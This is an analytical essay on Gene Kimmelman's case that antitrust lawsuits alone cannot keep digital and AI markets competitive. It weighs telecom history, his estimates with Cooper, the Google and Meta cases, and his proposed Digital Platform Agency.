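# Gene Kimmelman's argument that antitrust enforcement alone cannot discipline digital and AI markets

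## Kimmelman's career and the lessons he drew from telecommunications

Gene Kimmelman is an American consumer advocate and former Justice Department official who specialises in competition policy, the rules that govern how companies may compete. He argues that lawsuits, which are brought one at a time and usually after the damage is done, cannot keep digital markets open on their own, and that the United States also needs an expert regulator that can set rules in advance. In 2020 he proposed such a regulator, the Digital Platform Agency, with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the lawyer Phil Verveer. Kimmelman had developed his reasoning in disputes about telephone and cable companies, before he turned to platforms such as Google and Facebook. He developed much of it with Mark Cooper, then research director of the Consumer Federation of America.

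Kimmelman started at Public Citizen, the advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded, and moved to the Consumer Federation, an association of non-profit consumer groups. He then worked for the Senate's antitrust subcommittee and for Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. From 2009 to 2012, under President Obama, he was chief counsel for competition policy in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Later he ran Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns on communications and internet policy, returned to the Justice Department under President Biden, and held posts at Yale's Tobin Center and at Harvard. He therefore often writes about disputes he took part in. He was in the Antitrust Division when it sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile, and he testified in the Senate against a Comcast merger that he and Cooper later analysed in print.

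### Two ways to control a dominant firm

Antitrust enforcement is action by agencies or private parties, usually in court, against mergers or conduct that unlawfully reduce competition. The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, is little more than a page long, covers the whole economy, and leaves the hard questions to generalist federal judges. Under ex ante regulation, a legislature or agency writes rules that bind firms in advance, without anyone having to prove in each case that a firm broke the law. The regulator Kimmelman knows best is the FCC, which Congress set up in 1934 to oversee communications.

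Communications markets make the choice between these tools harder because they have network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Telephones are the standard example. *Antitrust and Regulation* (Carlton and Picker 2014) recounts that in the early 1900s half of American cities with more than 5,000 people had competing local telephone companies. A customer of one company could not call a customer of another, so anyone who wanted to reach the whole town might need several phones. AT&T bought up its rivals and joined the networks together. Economists say a market tips when it shifts from several rivals to one dominant firm that is then hard to displace. The federal regulator of the day helped the telephone market tip by approving, over thirteen years, 271 of the 274 acquisitions that AT&T put before it.

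A court or agency can impose a structural remedy on a dominant firm, which splits the firm or makes it sell part of itself. The famous example is the 1982 decree that separated AT&T's long-distance business from its local companies. A conduct remedy leaves the firm whole and orders it to behave differently. In 2011 the Justice Department and the FCC let Comcast, the largest cable company, take over NBCUniversal on condition that it treat rival channels and online video services fairly. Kimmelman and Cooper (2015), in *Antitrust and Economic Regulation*, report that Bloomberg TV then needed about three years to enforce one straightforward condition, and they take the episode to justify the antitrust authorities' reluctance to use conduct remedies. The example is awkward for them because Bloomberg was pressing its complaint at the FCC, so the delay happened at the regulator, and ex ante regulation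 consists largely of rules about conduct.

### The argument of the two papers

Kimmelman and Cooper made their case at length in the 2015 article and again, with more numbers, in a paper for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Both use a framework from industrial economics in which an industry's basic conditions, such as its technology and costs, shape its structure, meaning the number and size of its firms. Structure shapes conduct, and conduct produces performance, which is measured by prices, quality and innovation. Antitrust can intervene only at certain points in that chain.

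In a conduct case, enforcers observe a bad outcome and work back to the behaviour that caused it. High concentration serves mainly to make the accusation more plausible. Kimmelman and Cooper (2017) write in *A communications oligopoly on steroids* that the tools generally come into play only when someone can demonstrate abuse. A firm that is merely large and charges high prices is safe. Merger review is the one forward-looking part of antitrust, because enforcers start from market structure and predict harm, but they can use it only when there is a merger to review.

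Neither kind of case changes the basic conditions that limit competition. A second cable network costs a great deal to build and serves the same houses as the first, so most places will support only one or two. The owner of the existing network may also gain by refusing to connect rivals or by charging them heavily for it. A court can punish a particular abuse of that position, but it cannot make a second network cheap to build.

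The authors base most of their argument on a difference between the agencies' mandates. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two general antitrust agencies, are meant to prevent the loss of competition, while Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to promote competition and serve the public interest. "Antitrust could not take cable from monopoly to competitive market," they write in 2015, whereas a 1992 law that gave satellite companies access to cable programming enabled a rival industry to get started. They give the early history of the internet as another example. A 1968 FCC decision let customers attach their own equipment to AT&T's lines, which opened the way for the home modem, and a series of related rulings made AT&T carry data without discrimination. Neither step required proof of an antitrust violation. The FCC then left the services that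 ran over the lines alone, and the authors regard that restraint as half of the achievement.

### What went wrong after 1996

Congress meant the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to bring competition to an industry of local monopolies. The act removed the bans that had kept telephone and cable companies out of each other's markets and required the established telephone companies to share parts of their networks with new competitors. Regulators were to lift the old rules only where competition had made them unnecessary. Kimmelman and Cooper largely accept this design but complain that policymakers lifted the rules before competition had developed. From 1999, for instance, the FCC began to deregulate the high-speed lines that connect cash machines, branch offices and mobile phone towers. Its own data later showed that at least 70 percent of the customers for these lines were buying from an outright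 monopolist.

The regional telephone companies created by the AT&T breakup then merged into Verizon and a new AT&T, and local cable systems merged into Comcast and Charter. Hardly any cable or telephone company built a network in the territory of another company of its kind, and telephone companies were slow to offer video. Firms that wanted to grow bought their neighbours instead. This seems the most damaging item on the list, because a neighbour was also the most likely competitor, with the staff and equipment to build a rival network. Officials hoped that competition between cable and telephone networks would make up for the loss, but Kimmelman and Cooper call that hope false.

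This account of how a market stays closed is persuasive, but it is a weaker argument for regulators, since the industry had an expert regulator with broad powers throughout, and that regulator did much of the deregulating. The authors fairly blame both lax antitrust and lax regulation, but that doesn't explain why the next regulator should do better. Their history of the FCC's broadband rules raises the same doubt. By 2015 the agency had issued four sets of rules in a dozen years, and federal appeals courts had reversed it three times. In 2017 Congress cancelled the agency's privacy rule for broadband companies, and a new chairman was preparing to undo the FCC's ban on discrimination against internet traffic.

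### The numbers

In the 2017 paper, Kimmelman and Cooper estimate that cable, broadband and telephone prices were about 25 percent above the competitive level. By their estimate, this cost a typical household more than $45 a month, or $540 a year, and all consumers almost $60 billion a year. Cooper's figures come from a 240-page report he launched through a Consumer Federation of America press release, *A “Tight Oligopoly on Steroids” Costs Digital Communications Consumers $60 Billion* (2016). The press release also urged the government to reject AT&T's purchase of Time Warner.

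The paper describes the 25 percent inconsistently, in one place as the amount by which prices exceed the competitive level and in another as the overcharge's share of the household's bill. If the overcharge were a quarter of the bill, prices would be a third above the competitive level. The paper also puts a typical middle-income household's spending on these services at about $2,700 a year. The $540 overcharge is 20 percent of that, or 25 percent of the remaining $2,160. The first description therefore fits the paper's spending figure better, although the two calculations may not cover quite the same services.

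Alongside the prices the authors report how concentrated the markets were, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four equal firms produce an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopolist produces 100² = 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so four unequal firms score higher than four equal ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page uses the example of a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 2,600. Kimmelman and Cooper found national values between 2,800 and 6,600, equivalent to about three and a half equal firms at the low end and one and a half at the high end. Local markets, where people buy the service, were even more concentrated.

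They compared these values with 2,500, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2010 merger guidelines. In 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC issued new guidelines, in which *Guideline 1* restored the 1,800 threshold used from 1982 to 2010, because the agencies concluded that it better reflected the law and the risk of harm. A merger that leaves a market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points is now presumptively illegal. The increase is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so a firm with 20 percent that buys one with 5 percent adds 200. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines when it took office, according to The Global Legal Post. By the current standard, the markets in the paper look worse than they did in 2017. But the threshold applies to mergers, and a market can stay at 6,600 for decades without anyone breaking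 the law, which is roughly Kimmelman's point.

The profit figures are much weaker. Cooper derived the overcharges mainly from EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The paper gives EBITDA margins of 50 to 90 percent for the telecommunications companies, against a national average of "just under 15 percent", and calls the difference astronomical. But EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which is how accounts record the cost of equipment wearing out, and network companies have a lot of equipment. A hypothetical network operator with $100 of sales, $50 of running costs and $35 of depreciation has an EBITDA of $50 but earns only $15 after depreciation. A shop with the same sales, $85 of running costs and $3 of depreciation has an EBITDA of $15 and earns $12 after depreciation. Counting depreciation reduces the gap between them from $35 to $3.

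The 15 percent benchmark is also flawed. The endnote to that passage quotes an Investopedia entry in which the only similar number is 14.7, the average ratio of a company's total value to its EBITDA. Investors use that ratio to price companies, and it doesn't measure the share of revenue that companies keep as profit. If the 15 percent came from that number, the comparison is a mistake.

None of this shows that the prices were competitive. In the market for business lines, where the FCC collected detailed data, the paper reports that prices were 43 percent lower where eight or more companies competed. That evidence does not depend on EBITDA, and it supports the direction of Cooper's estimate. The size of the estimate, $60 billion, depends on how much of the companies' margin was paying for the network, which EBITDA by definition does not measure.

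### The merger that antitrust stopped

The strongest evidence in the 2017 paper concerns mobile phones. In 2011 AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile, the smallest of the four national carriers and the one most inclined to undercut the others. The Justice Department sued, and AT&T gave up. T-Mobile received a large cash payment and radio spectrum as a breakup fee, and it set out to win customers on price and terms. Kimmelman and Cooper calculate that by 2015 the average carrier's monthly revenue per user was $4 to $5 below the earlier trend. At $4 a month, consumers saved more than $11 billion a year.

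The calculation assumes that the old trend would have continued and attributes the whole gap to the failed merger. Some of the gap probably arose because carriers stopped folding the price of the handset into the monthly plan in those years, which lowered the service bill without saving customers the same amount overall. Kimmelman is also praising a decision his own division made while he worked there. Even so, the carriers responded to T-Mobile, and long contracts largely disappeared.

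Here antitrust worked before the harm occurred. That fits the theory, since merger review is the forward-looking part of antitrust. It also creates a difficulty, because the authors find meaningful competition only in wireless and trace it to a lawsuit. One could conclude that the industry needed more such suits when the regional telephone companies were merging. The authors' general position supplies a partial answer, which is that blocking a merger preserves an existing rival, and most cable customers had no such rival to preserve. The protection also does not last forever. T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, reducing the number of national carriers from four to three.

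### The opposite reading of the same history

Carlton and Picker conclude from more than a century of American experience that antitrust has worked better than regulation. They argue that regulators tend to serve the industries they oversee or other organised interests, and that their policies shift with each change of president, while federal judges are independent and hard to lobby. The results of deregulation provide good evidence for their view. Typical estimates are that air fares fell by 20 percent or more after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. Trucking rates for small shipments were more than 20 percent higher in states that still controlled entry than in states that did not.

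Their telephone history bears most directly on Kimmelman. To compete with AT&T in long-distance calling, MCI needed to connect to AT&T's local networks. In 1978 the FCC refused to order a connection, because AT&T had persuaded it that MCI would take the profitable routes and upset the existing rate structure. An appeals court overruled the agency. MCI had meanwhile brought an antitrust suit, and in 1980 a jury found that AT&T had broken the law. The suit took six years to reach a verdict, which helps Kimmelman's case that courts are slow, but in this dispute the courts opened the market after the expert agency had sided with the monopolist.

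Kimmelman and Cooper reply in their papers that communications differs from trucking and air travel. An airline can move a plane to a new route next month, but a cable company has to dig up the street. When Congress deregulated cable in 1984, it expected a second cable company to enter the market, but none did and prices rose steeply. Kimmelman and Cooper concede in 2015 that regulation has often hindered competition, and they count the breakup of AT&T among antitrust's successes. They mainly defend a rule of open access to the network, which is very different from the control of fares and routes that Carlton and Picker criticise.

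On that narrower question the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Carlton and Picker write that antitrust "struggles with saying yes": judges can forbid a merger, but they are badly placed to set a price or spell out how a company must share its network with a rival. If someone has to do those jobs, Carlton and Picker would choose a regulator. They also approve of the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Trinko*, which held that antitrust law did not require Verizon to help a competitor enter its local market. Carlton consulted on that case and has worked as an expert for AT&T and Verizon, so both sides include people who have taken part in the industry's disputes. Some of the remaining disagreement is about goals. Carlton and Picker judge a policy chiefly by prices, and they treat cheap service for rural customers at the expense of urban ones as a typical favour to a special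 interest. Kimmelman and Cooper consider universal service one of the purposes of communications policy, and evidence about air fares can't resolve that difference.

Near the end of their 2015 article, Kimmelman and Cooper pointed out that a company like Comcast answered to both the FCC and the antitrust agencies, while Facebook, Amazon and Google answered only to the antitrust agencies. They did not yet see "a massive problem", but they thought these platforms "could tip toward substantial market dominance", and they asked whether the antitrust agencies would act in time.

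## Why he thinks lawsuits come too late in markets that tip

By 2019 Kimmelman had decided that antitrust enforcement would not be enough even if the agencies acted. He explained why in *The Right Way to Regulate Digital Platforms*, a policy paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, and in a shorter *Fortune* article with Charlotte Slaiman, a former FTC lawyer who worked with him at Public Knowledge. His reasoning resembles his account of cable, except that the main barrier to competition is attracting users rather than the cost of building a network. For example, a company can write the software for a rival social network and still have no users.

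### How a lead hardens

Tipping starts with network effects, since people join the network their friends use and sellers go where the buyers are. Platforms also have economies of scale, because serving one more user costs almost nothing once the software exists, and economies of scope, because data from one service improve another. *Only Regulation Can Jumpstart Competition in Big Tech* (Kimmelman and Slaiman, 2019) describes a traveller whose email and maps both come from Google. Google can work out when the traveller should leave for the airport, while a rival maps app has no data about the flight. Data also make advertising more profitable, which widens the gap between the leader and a newcomer.

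Users' habits then protect the leader. Users rarely scroll far down a page of results, and they accept default settings. They also mostly stay with one platform for each purpose, which economists call single-homing. Kimmelman and Slaiman point out that hardly anyone tries Bing every few months to see whether it has caught up with Google. Single-homing gives a platform bottleneck power, meaning control over access to customers or suppliers who mostly rely on that platform alone. A seller who wants to reach those customers has to accept the platform's terms.

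Some of those sellers are also potential competitors. A company that reaches customers through a platform may later reach them directly and make the platform less necessary, which is what Microsoft feared from Netscape's web browser in the 1990s. The platform therefore has a reason to hold such companies back with exclusive contracts, bundling or technical incompatibilities. Kimmelman writes in the Shorenstein Center paper that when this works, investors become wary of start-ups that would challenge a dominant platform and prefer ones that hope to sell themselves to it early. With few challengers getting funded, the platform's head start becomes very hard to overcome.

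These links are not equally strong for every company. Facebook becomes more useful to its users as more people join, but people who search on Google benefit from other people's searches only through the data they leave behind. Amazon customers can easily visit another online shop. In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), Herbert Hovenkamp, one of the most cited American antitrust scholars, argued that most of the big platforms are not winner-take-all businesses, partly because rivals can offer something different and customers can use several services at once. He concluded that competition can be made to work in most of these businesses. Kimmelman's argument allows for this objection because it depends on how many people use only one service, which varies by market.

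### What a lawsuit cannot easily reach

Kimmelman's most basic objection, which he also made in his papers with Cooper, is that a firm can dominate a market without breaking antitrust law. When a firm does break the law, Kimmelman and Slaiman write, enforcers can stop the violation and sometimes try to replace the competition it blocked. But enforcers cannot use one violation to repair the whole market, because courts would find such a remedy over-broad. The Google cases later tested this prediction.

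His other objections are more practical. In *The need for regulation of big tech beyond antitrust*, published by Brookings, he, Tom Wheeler and Phil Verveer called enforcement "inherently uncertain in outcome, reliably lengthy in process" and a response after the fact. Delay matters more on a platform than in most industries, because a small company that drops down the search results may fail long before a court hears the case. Uncertainty makes this worse, because investors can't count on the government winning.

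Harm is also hard to measure when a service is free. Suppose a user's attention and data earn a platform $8 a month and the service costs $3 to run. Strong competition would push the platform to give the user up to $5 a month, in cash or in better service. If the platform gives nothing back, the user is up to $5 a month worse off, even though the price is still zero. Kimmelman thinks many digital markets have a negative competitive price of this kind. Enforcers used to measuring price increases would have to put a value on extra advertisements, or on a default setting that steers people towards whatever earns the platform most.

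A platform can also disadvantage a rival in small ways, such as ranking the rival's product a little lower, giving it less space on the page, or studying its sales data before launching a copy. Kimmelman writes that antitrust can deal with extreme cases but is less useful against many subtle ones.

Acquisitions raise a similar difficulty. Companies must notify the agencies only of mergers above a certain value, and a platform can buy a young competitor for less. Even when the agencies review such a deal, they have to guess whether a small company in a neighbouring market would have grown into a rival. Predicting this looks like the bigger problem, because the FTC let Facebook buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014, both far above any notification threshold.

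Finally, Kimmelman doubts that generalist enforcers and judges can supervise technology. Interoperability, the ability of rival services to connect and exchange data or messages, needs detailed technical rules, frequent updates and quick decisions when firms disagree. He would give that work to a specialised regulator.

### Google search, from the contracts to the appeal

Google's search business is the best available test of this argument because a court has made detailed findings about how its lead lasted. Judge Amit Mehta summarised his findings from a year earlier in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies. He had found that for more than a decade Google made agreements to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, the one people get without choosing. The California Lawyers Association lists Apple, Mozilla, Verizon, AT&T,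 Samsung and Motorola among the partners. The agreements kept rivals from collecting the queries they needed to improve, and discouraged other firms from entering. Google used this query data to improve its own results and earned monopoly profits on search advertising.

This closely fits the chain Kimmelman describes, except that Google paid billions of dollars to be the default search engine that users then stayed with. The difference matters for his argument because a court can ban such contracts but can't ban users' habits. Ending the contracts should reopen the market if they were the main source of Google's lead, but Google will keep that lead if it came mostly from scale and habit.

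Kimmelman later co-wrote an article on this mechanism. According to ProMarket's *Gene Kimmelman* page, the article treats the default as central to the case, reviews the behavioural economics and the empirical evidence, and suggests several conduct and structural remedies to open up search. So he saw some value in the lawsuit, and he wanted the court to do more than ban the old contracts.

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020. On 5 August 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law; he issued his remedies opinion on 2 September 2025 and entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025 (Badini, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, 2025). The government waited three years and nine months for a finding of liability and more than five years for a final judgment. Google gave notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US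 Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026), and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed against the remedy on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Both sides then asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

More than six years after the complaint, the appeal is still pending, and Google could win it. Google's conduct began before August 2014, at least eleven years before the order that was supposed to end it.

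At least six of the eleven years passed before the government sued, so the courts caused only part of the delay. The FTC had closed an investigation of Google's search practices in January 2013 without going to court. An expert regulator might have been equally slow to see the problem, as the FCC's record with AT&T suggests, but it could have acted without first proving a violation.

### The remedy and the arrival of generative AI

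Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals, and his final judgment limits default contracts to one year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and supply them with search results and ads while they build their own systems. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, to ban payments for defaults, or to require choice screens, on which users pick a search engine. He wrote that courts should approach designing remedies "with a healthy dose of humility", and noted that his court had no expertise in running a search engine or engineering AI.

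No witness at the 2023 liability trial described generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing treated it as central. Mehta wrote that it "changed the course of this case", and it led him to order a wider and milder remedy.

Mehta widened the remedy to stop Google from carrying its dominance in search over into chatbots. The limits on contracts therefore cover Google's Gemini app, and an AI company such as OpenAI can qualify for the shared data. Google objected that AI products lay outside the markets in the case. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which accompanied the final judgment, Mehta kept AI products in the order, but only those that mainly answer questions on a wide range of topics.

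The remedy became milder because Google seemed to have serious challengers. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes Mehta's observation that hundreds of billions of dollars were going to companies whose AI products threatened traditional search. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) describes the ruling as a decision to let the market work. That description is too strong, since the order forces Google to give data to its competitors, but it does explain why Mehta went no further.

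Kimmelman's side can say that the Google search case took so long that the market changed partway through, and the judge had to write a remedy for products the trial had barely considered. His critics can fairly answer that the challenge to Google came from companies that no platform regulator had helped. Those companies raised enormous sums, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors avoid anyone who threatens a dominant platform. One could reply that the investors backed a new kind of product and not another search engine. Mehta also found in 2025 that no existing rival had taken market share from Google, that no new competitor had entered, and that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. His findings show that a firm in a tipped market can face a threat from outside it, but not that the market has reopened.

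### Advertising technology and Meta

The government's second case against Google concerned the software that places advertisements on websites. The government sued in 2023 and won a ruling of illegal monopoly in 2025, and Judge Leonie Brinkema issued the remedy on 2 September 2026. She ordered Google to change the system but declined to break it up, as ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she rejected both a sale of AdX, Google's advertising exchange, and a proposal to publish the code that runs auctions in Google's tool for website owners. She held that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

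This case took about three and a half years from complaint to remedy, less time than the search case. But the Justice Department had warned Brinkema that if Google kept all its technology, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". Kimmelman has the same worry about subtle discrimination, and the conduct remedy now depends on a monitor being able to detect it.

The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45 percent in the year after the search remedy. Critics of the rulings sometimes cite this rise, but it is weak evidence of how strong the remedy was, because enthusiasm about AI accounts for at least part of it.

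The FTC did worse against Meta, the owner of Facebook. It sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against it. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, and had failed because people now spent so much time on TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

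Boasberg's ruling supports Kimmelman on timing, since a case that might have succeeded in 2015 failed a decade later. It gives much less support to his claim about tipping. Facebook was his standard example of a network that nobody could challenge, yet TikTok took much of Facebook users' time without any interoperability rule. Kimmelman could reply that people watch videos on TikTok but still need Facebook to reach their relatives. The FTC made a similar argument at trial, and Boasberg was not persuaded.

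### Limits of the law and choices by judges

Hovenkamp prefers antitrust to regulation for the same companies. He argues that a court examines one firm's conduct in one market, whereas a statute has to generalise across businesses as different as Amazon and Facebook. He also thinks that breaking up firms with large economies of scale is usually a mistake, so the refusal to split Google is not a failure by his standard. The two Google orders illustrate his point about generalising. Mehta's rules cover defaults and search data, Brinkema's cover advertising tools, and neither set would make sense for the other market.

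Other defenders of enforcement think the remedies were far too weak, but they blame people rather than the law. Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup*, Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accuses both judges of cowardice. He adds that years of litigation kept Google from making disruptive acquisitions, although Google agreed in 2025 to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion while both cases were running. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcer who now leads a technology policy clinic at Princeton, puts more of the blame on the government. He thinks it focused on proving the violation and never assembled the engineers who could have rebutted Google's claim that its systems were nearly impossible to separate. Lynn largely agrees. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that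 all three attempts to break up a major technology company have failed, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

In the search case, Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for defaults because he expected that losing the money would hurt Google's partners, in some cases severely. He said he was prepared to revisit the question if competition did not recover. Lynn's complaint is fair on this point, because the law did not force Mehta's choice. The Supreme Court has held that once the government proves a violation, judges should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour, so a bolder judge could have imposed the ban.

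Mehta refused several other remedies on legal grounds. He found no legal or factual basis for the plaintiffs' proposed ban on self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products, because the case was about default contracts. He rejected a demand to give website publishers more control over their content, partly because it was "overly regulatory". He also declined to order the sale of Chrome, reasoning that Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restraints. Kimmelman and Slaiman had predicted this in 2019. Even a bolder judge would have had to connect each remedy to the violation, and a statute that removed that requirement would make judges act as regulators.

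To some extent Mehta has become a regulator. His judgment sets up a technical committee, and the companies that receive Google's data must meet security standards and prove every year that they still qualify. Mehta rejected the government's request to replace the yearly check with audits, because the harm would probably have happened by the time anyone had a reason to start one. This is Kimmelman's argument for ex ante regulation, and an antitrust judge adopted it to make his order work. The order also shows that a court can get technical help, so Kimmelman's point about expertise is weaker than his point about time. Speed remains a problem. In October 2026 Google and the enforcers were still disputing in court what the order required, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

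Kimmelman supports both regulation and stronger antitrust law. The Stigler Report of 2019, a study of digital platforms that he co-wrote for a committee at the University of Chicago, recommends that Congress undo decades of narrow court decisions. Its proposals would make it easier to win cases over refusals to deal with a rival, pricing below cost to drive rivals out, and product designs that shut them out. Plaintiffs would need less proof, and in some cases defendants would have to prove that their conduct was harmless. Such reforms could shorten trials and make their outcomes more predictable, but Kimmelman expects digital markets to keep tipping even after them.

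Some people with long experience of enforcement agree with Kimmelman. Bill Baer ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Obama and told Congress in *Submission of Bill Baer* (2020) that antitrust was the main focus of his career. In *Too little, too late* (September 2026), Baer and Wheeler argued that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. Wheeler is Kimmelman's co-author, so his agreement is hardly independent, but Baer had every professional reason to defend antitrust enforcement.

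The search appeal may still change the balance, because the states want the appeals court to impose the payment ban that Mehta refused. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their brief, which says that without the ban Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". If the states win, the ban will come more than six years after the government complained about the payments, which are at the centre of the case.

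## The regulator he proposes and the case for lighter rules

Kimmelman thinks courts alone should not decide questions like Google's payments for defaults. In the Shorenstein Center paper, he asks Congress to create an expert regulator that would promote competition in digital markets, not just maintain it, because he thinks too little competition is left. The regulator could sit inside the FTC or the FCC, though he prefers a new body. He revised the design twice in 2020. A February paper, attached to his Senate evidence, *Testimony of Gene Kimmelman* (2020), set limits on the regulator's powers. In August, *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020) named it the Digital Platform Agency and changed how it would write rules.

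### Which firms the rules would bind

Most of the rules would apply only to firms with bottleneck power, the control a platform has over access to customers who rely on it alone. Kimmelman takes the term from the Stigler Report. Bottleneck power is different from a large market share. A shop with 40 percent of sales has little of it if its customers also buy from three competitors, while a much smaller app store has a lot if its users can't install apps from anywhere else. Kimmelman doubts that the courts' existing definitions of market power would identify the right firms.

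The regulator would identify these firms through a formal rulemaking, with public comment. It could review the list at regular intervals, or decide a firm's status when it opens an investigation and keep that decision in force for some time. Either way, Kimmelman wants companies to know in advance which rules apply to them. Privacy rules would apply to all companies. A company could presumably contest its designation in court, with much the same evidence as in an antitrust trial, but the outcome would also settle the question for later complaints.

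### Interoperability

The regulator could order a dominant platform to connect with rival services. In Kimmelman's example, Facebook would have to let people on Snapchat communicate with their Facebook friends without leaving Snapchat. Suppose a Snapchat user has 100 friends on Facebook, only eight of whom also use Snapchat. Interoperability would let the user reach all 100 through Snapchat instead of just those eight, so the user would lose much less by leaving Facebook. Telephone companies and email already work this way.

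Facebook had offered a weaker form of connection through "Find My Friends", a feature that helped people who joined another network find their Facebook friends there. Kimmelman told the Senate that Facebook ended it for upstarts such as the video app Vine. Facebook still let users post simultaneously to Instagram, which it owned, and to Twitter, but a new network could not count on the same treatment.

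He is less sure how far the duty should go. "Find My Friends" would help the user in the example find only the eight friends already on Snapchat, while messaging between the services would let the user reach the other 92. He thinks a rule that made every network reproduce every feature would go too far, because networks compete by being different, as Twitter did with short messages. Fiona Scott Morton, the Yale economist who chaired the group behind the Stigler Report, defended a middle course at a 2020 Brookings Institution panel, *Could a New Digital Platform Agency Protect Consumers from Big Tech?* She argued that if networks share a standard format for images, they stop competing over the format, but newcomers can compete on privacy or the quality of news.

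Connecting networks also means moving personal data between them, including data about friends who never chose the second service. Kimmelman therefore makes interoperability depend on a strong privacy law that requires consent and gives people the right to have their data deleted. He cites the browsing history that Facebook collects across the web as especially sensitive, and says data that would do little for competition need not be shared. He also warns against a privacy law that bans all transfers, because it would protect the dominant network from competition. He wants one regulator to handle both interoperability and privacy, or two that coordinate closely.

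Kimmelman's papers treat interoperability as a complex job for specialists, which is more convincing than his claim in the Senate that the solution is "simple: mandate interoperability by law". Wheeler and colleagues quote the economist Stanley Besen, who points out that telephone companies only had to complete each other's calls, yet still fought over where to connect, at what quality and for what price. Besen expects data sharing to be at least as hard.

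### Non-discrimination

A non-discrimination rule would stop a platform with bottleneck power from favouring its own products over those of firms that need it to reach customers. It targets the small disadvantages that antitrust handles badly. In his testimony, Kimmelman cited Amazon, which sells goods on its own marketplace and also decides which seller wins the "Buy Box", the button most directly tied to a purchase. The regulator could also ban contracts that make sellers hand over customer data for the platform to use as it likes.

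Kimmelman concedes that it is hard to say where a platform ends and a product begins. A phone maker that installs its own app store may just be supplying part of the phone. But Amazon would be discriminating if it favoured Whole Foods, the grocery chain it owns, over other grocers on its marketplace. He also accepts that some self-preferencing is harmless, such as when the pharmacy chain CVS puts its own painkiller in front of Tylenol. He objects to it when the shop is dominant and the market tends to tip towards one firm.

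The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks users nearly always benefit when a platform favours its own products. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to Digital Antitrust Regulation*, from March 2025, gives the example of Google placing its own Maps above Yelp because Maps works smoothly with the rest of Google. The guide criticises the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) for banning such conduct without letting firms argue that it benefits users. This criticism applies less to Kimmelman, whose February 2020 paper would ban only "unreasonable discrimination". But someone would then have to decide what is reasonable, and such arguments are a large part of why antitrust cases are slow.

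Kimmelman proposes a fast complaints process run by specialists. If that failed, the regulator could order functional separation, under which a company keeps both businesses but runs them separately. He suggested that Congress could forbid the regulator to set prices or regulate ownership. The ban on setting prices may be hard to maintain, since a platform that must connect a rival can charge so much that the connection is worthless. At the Brookings Institution panel, Verveer admitted that disputes about money would eventually arise. Kimmelman pointed to cable television, where Congress had required non-discrimination and sent disputes to arbitration instead of having an agency set prices. He added that this "didn't work as well as it should have" and should have been quicker. Bloomberg, for example, waited three years at the FCC.

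### Merger review

Kimmelman would let the regulator review and block acquisitions alongside the antitrust agencies, as the FCC does in communications. The regulator would have to review every purchase, however small, by a platform with bottleneck power, and would approve only deals that expand competition. He concedes that it is very hard to tell whether a small company would have become a rival, so he would make the platform bear the uncertainty.

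Suppose a platform wants to buy a start-up that has a one-in-five chance of becoming a serious competitor. The antitrust agencies have to persuade a court that the deal is likely to harm competition, and at those odds they could easily lose. Under Kimmelman's standard, the platform has to show that the purchase expands competition, so the same uncertainty would probably block the deal.

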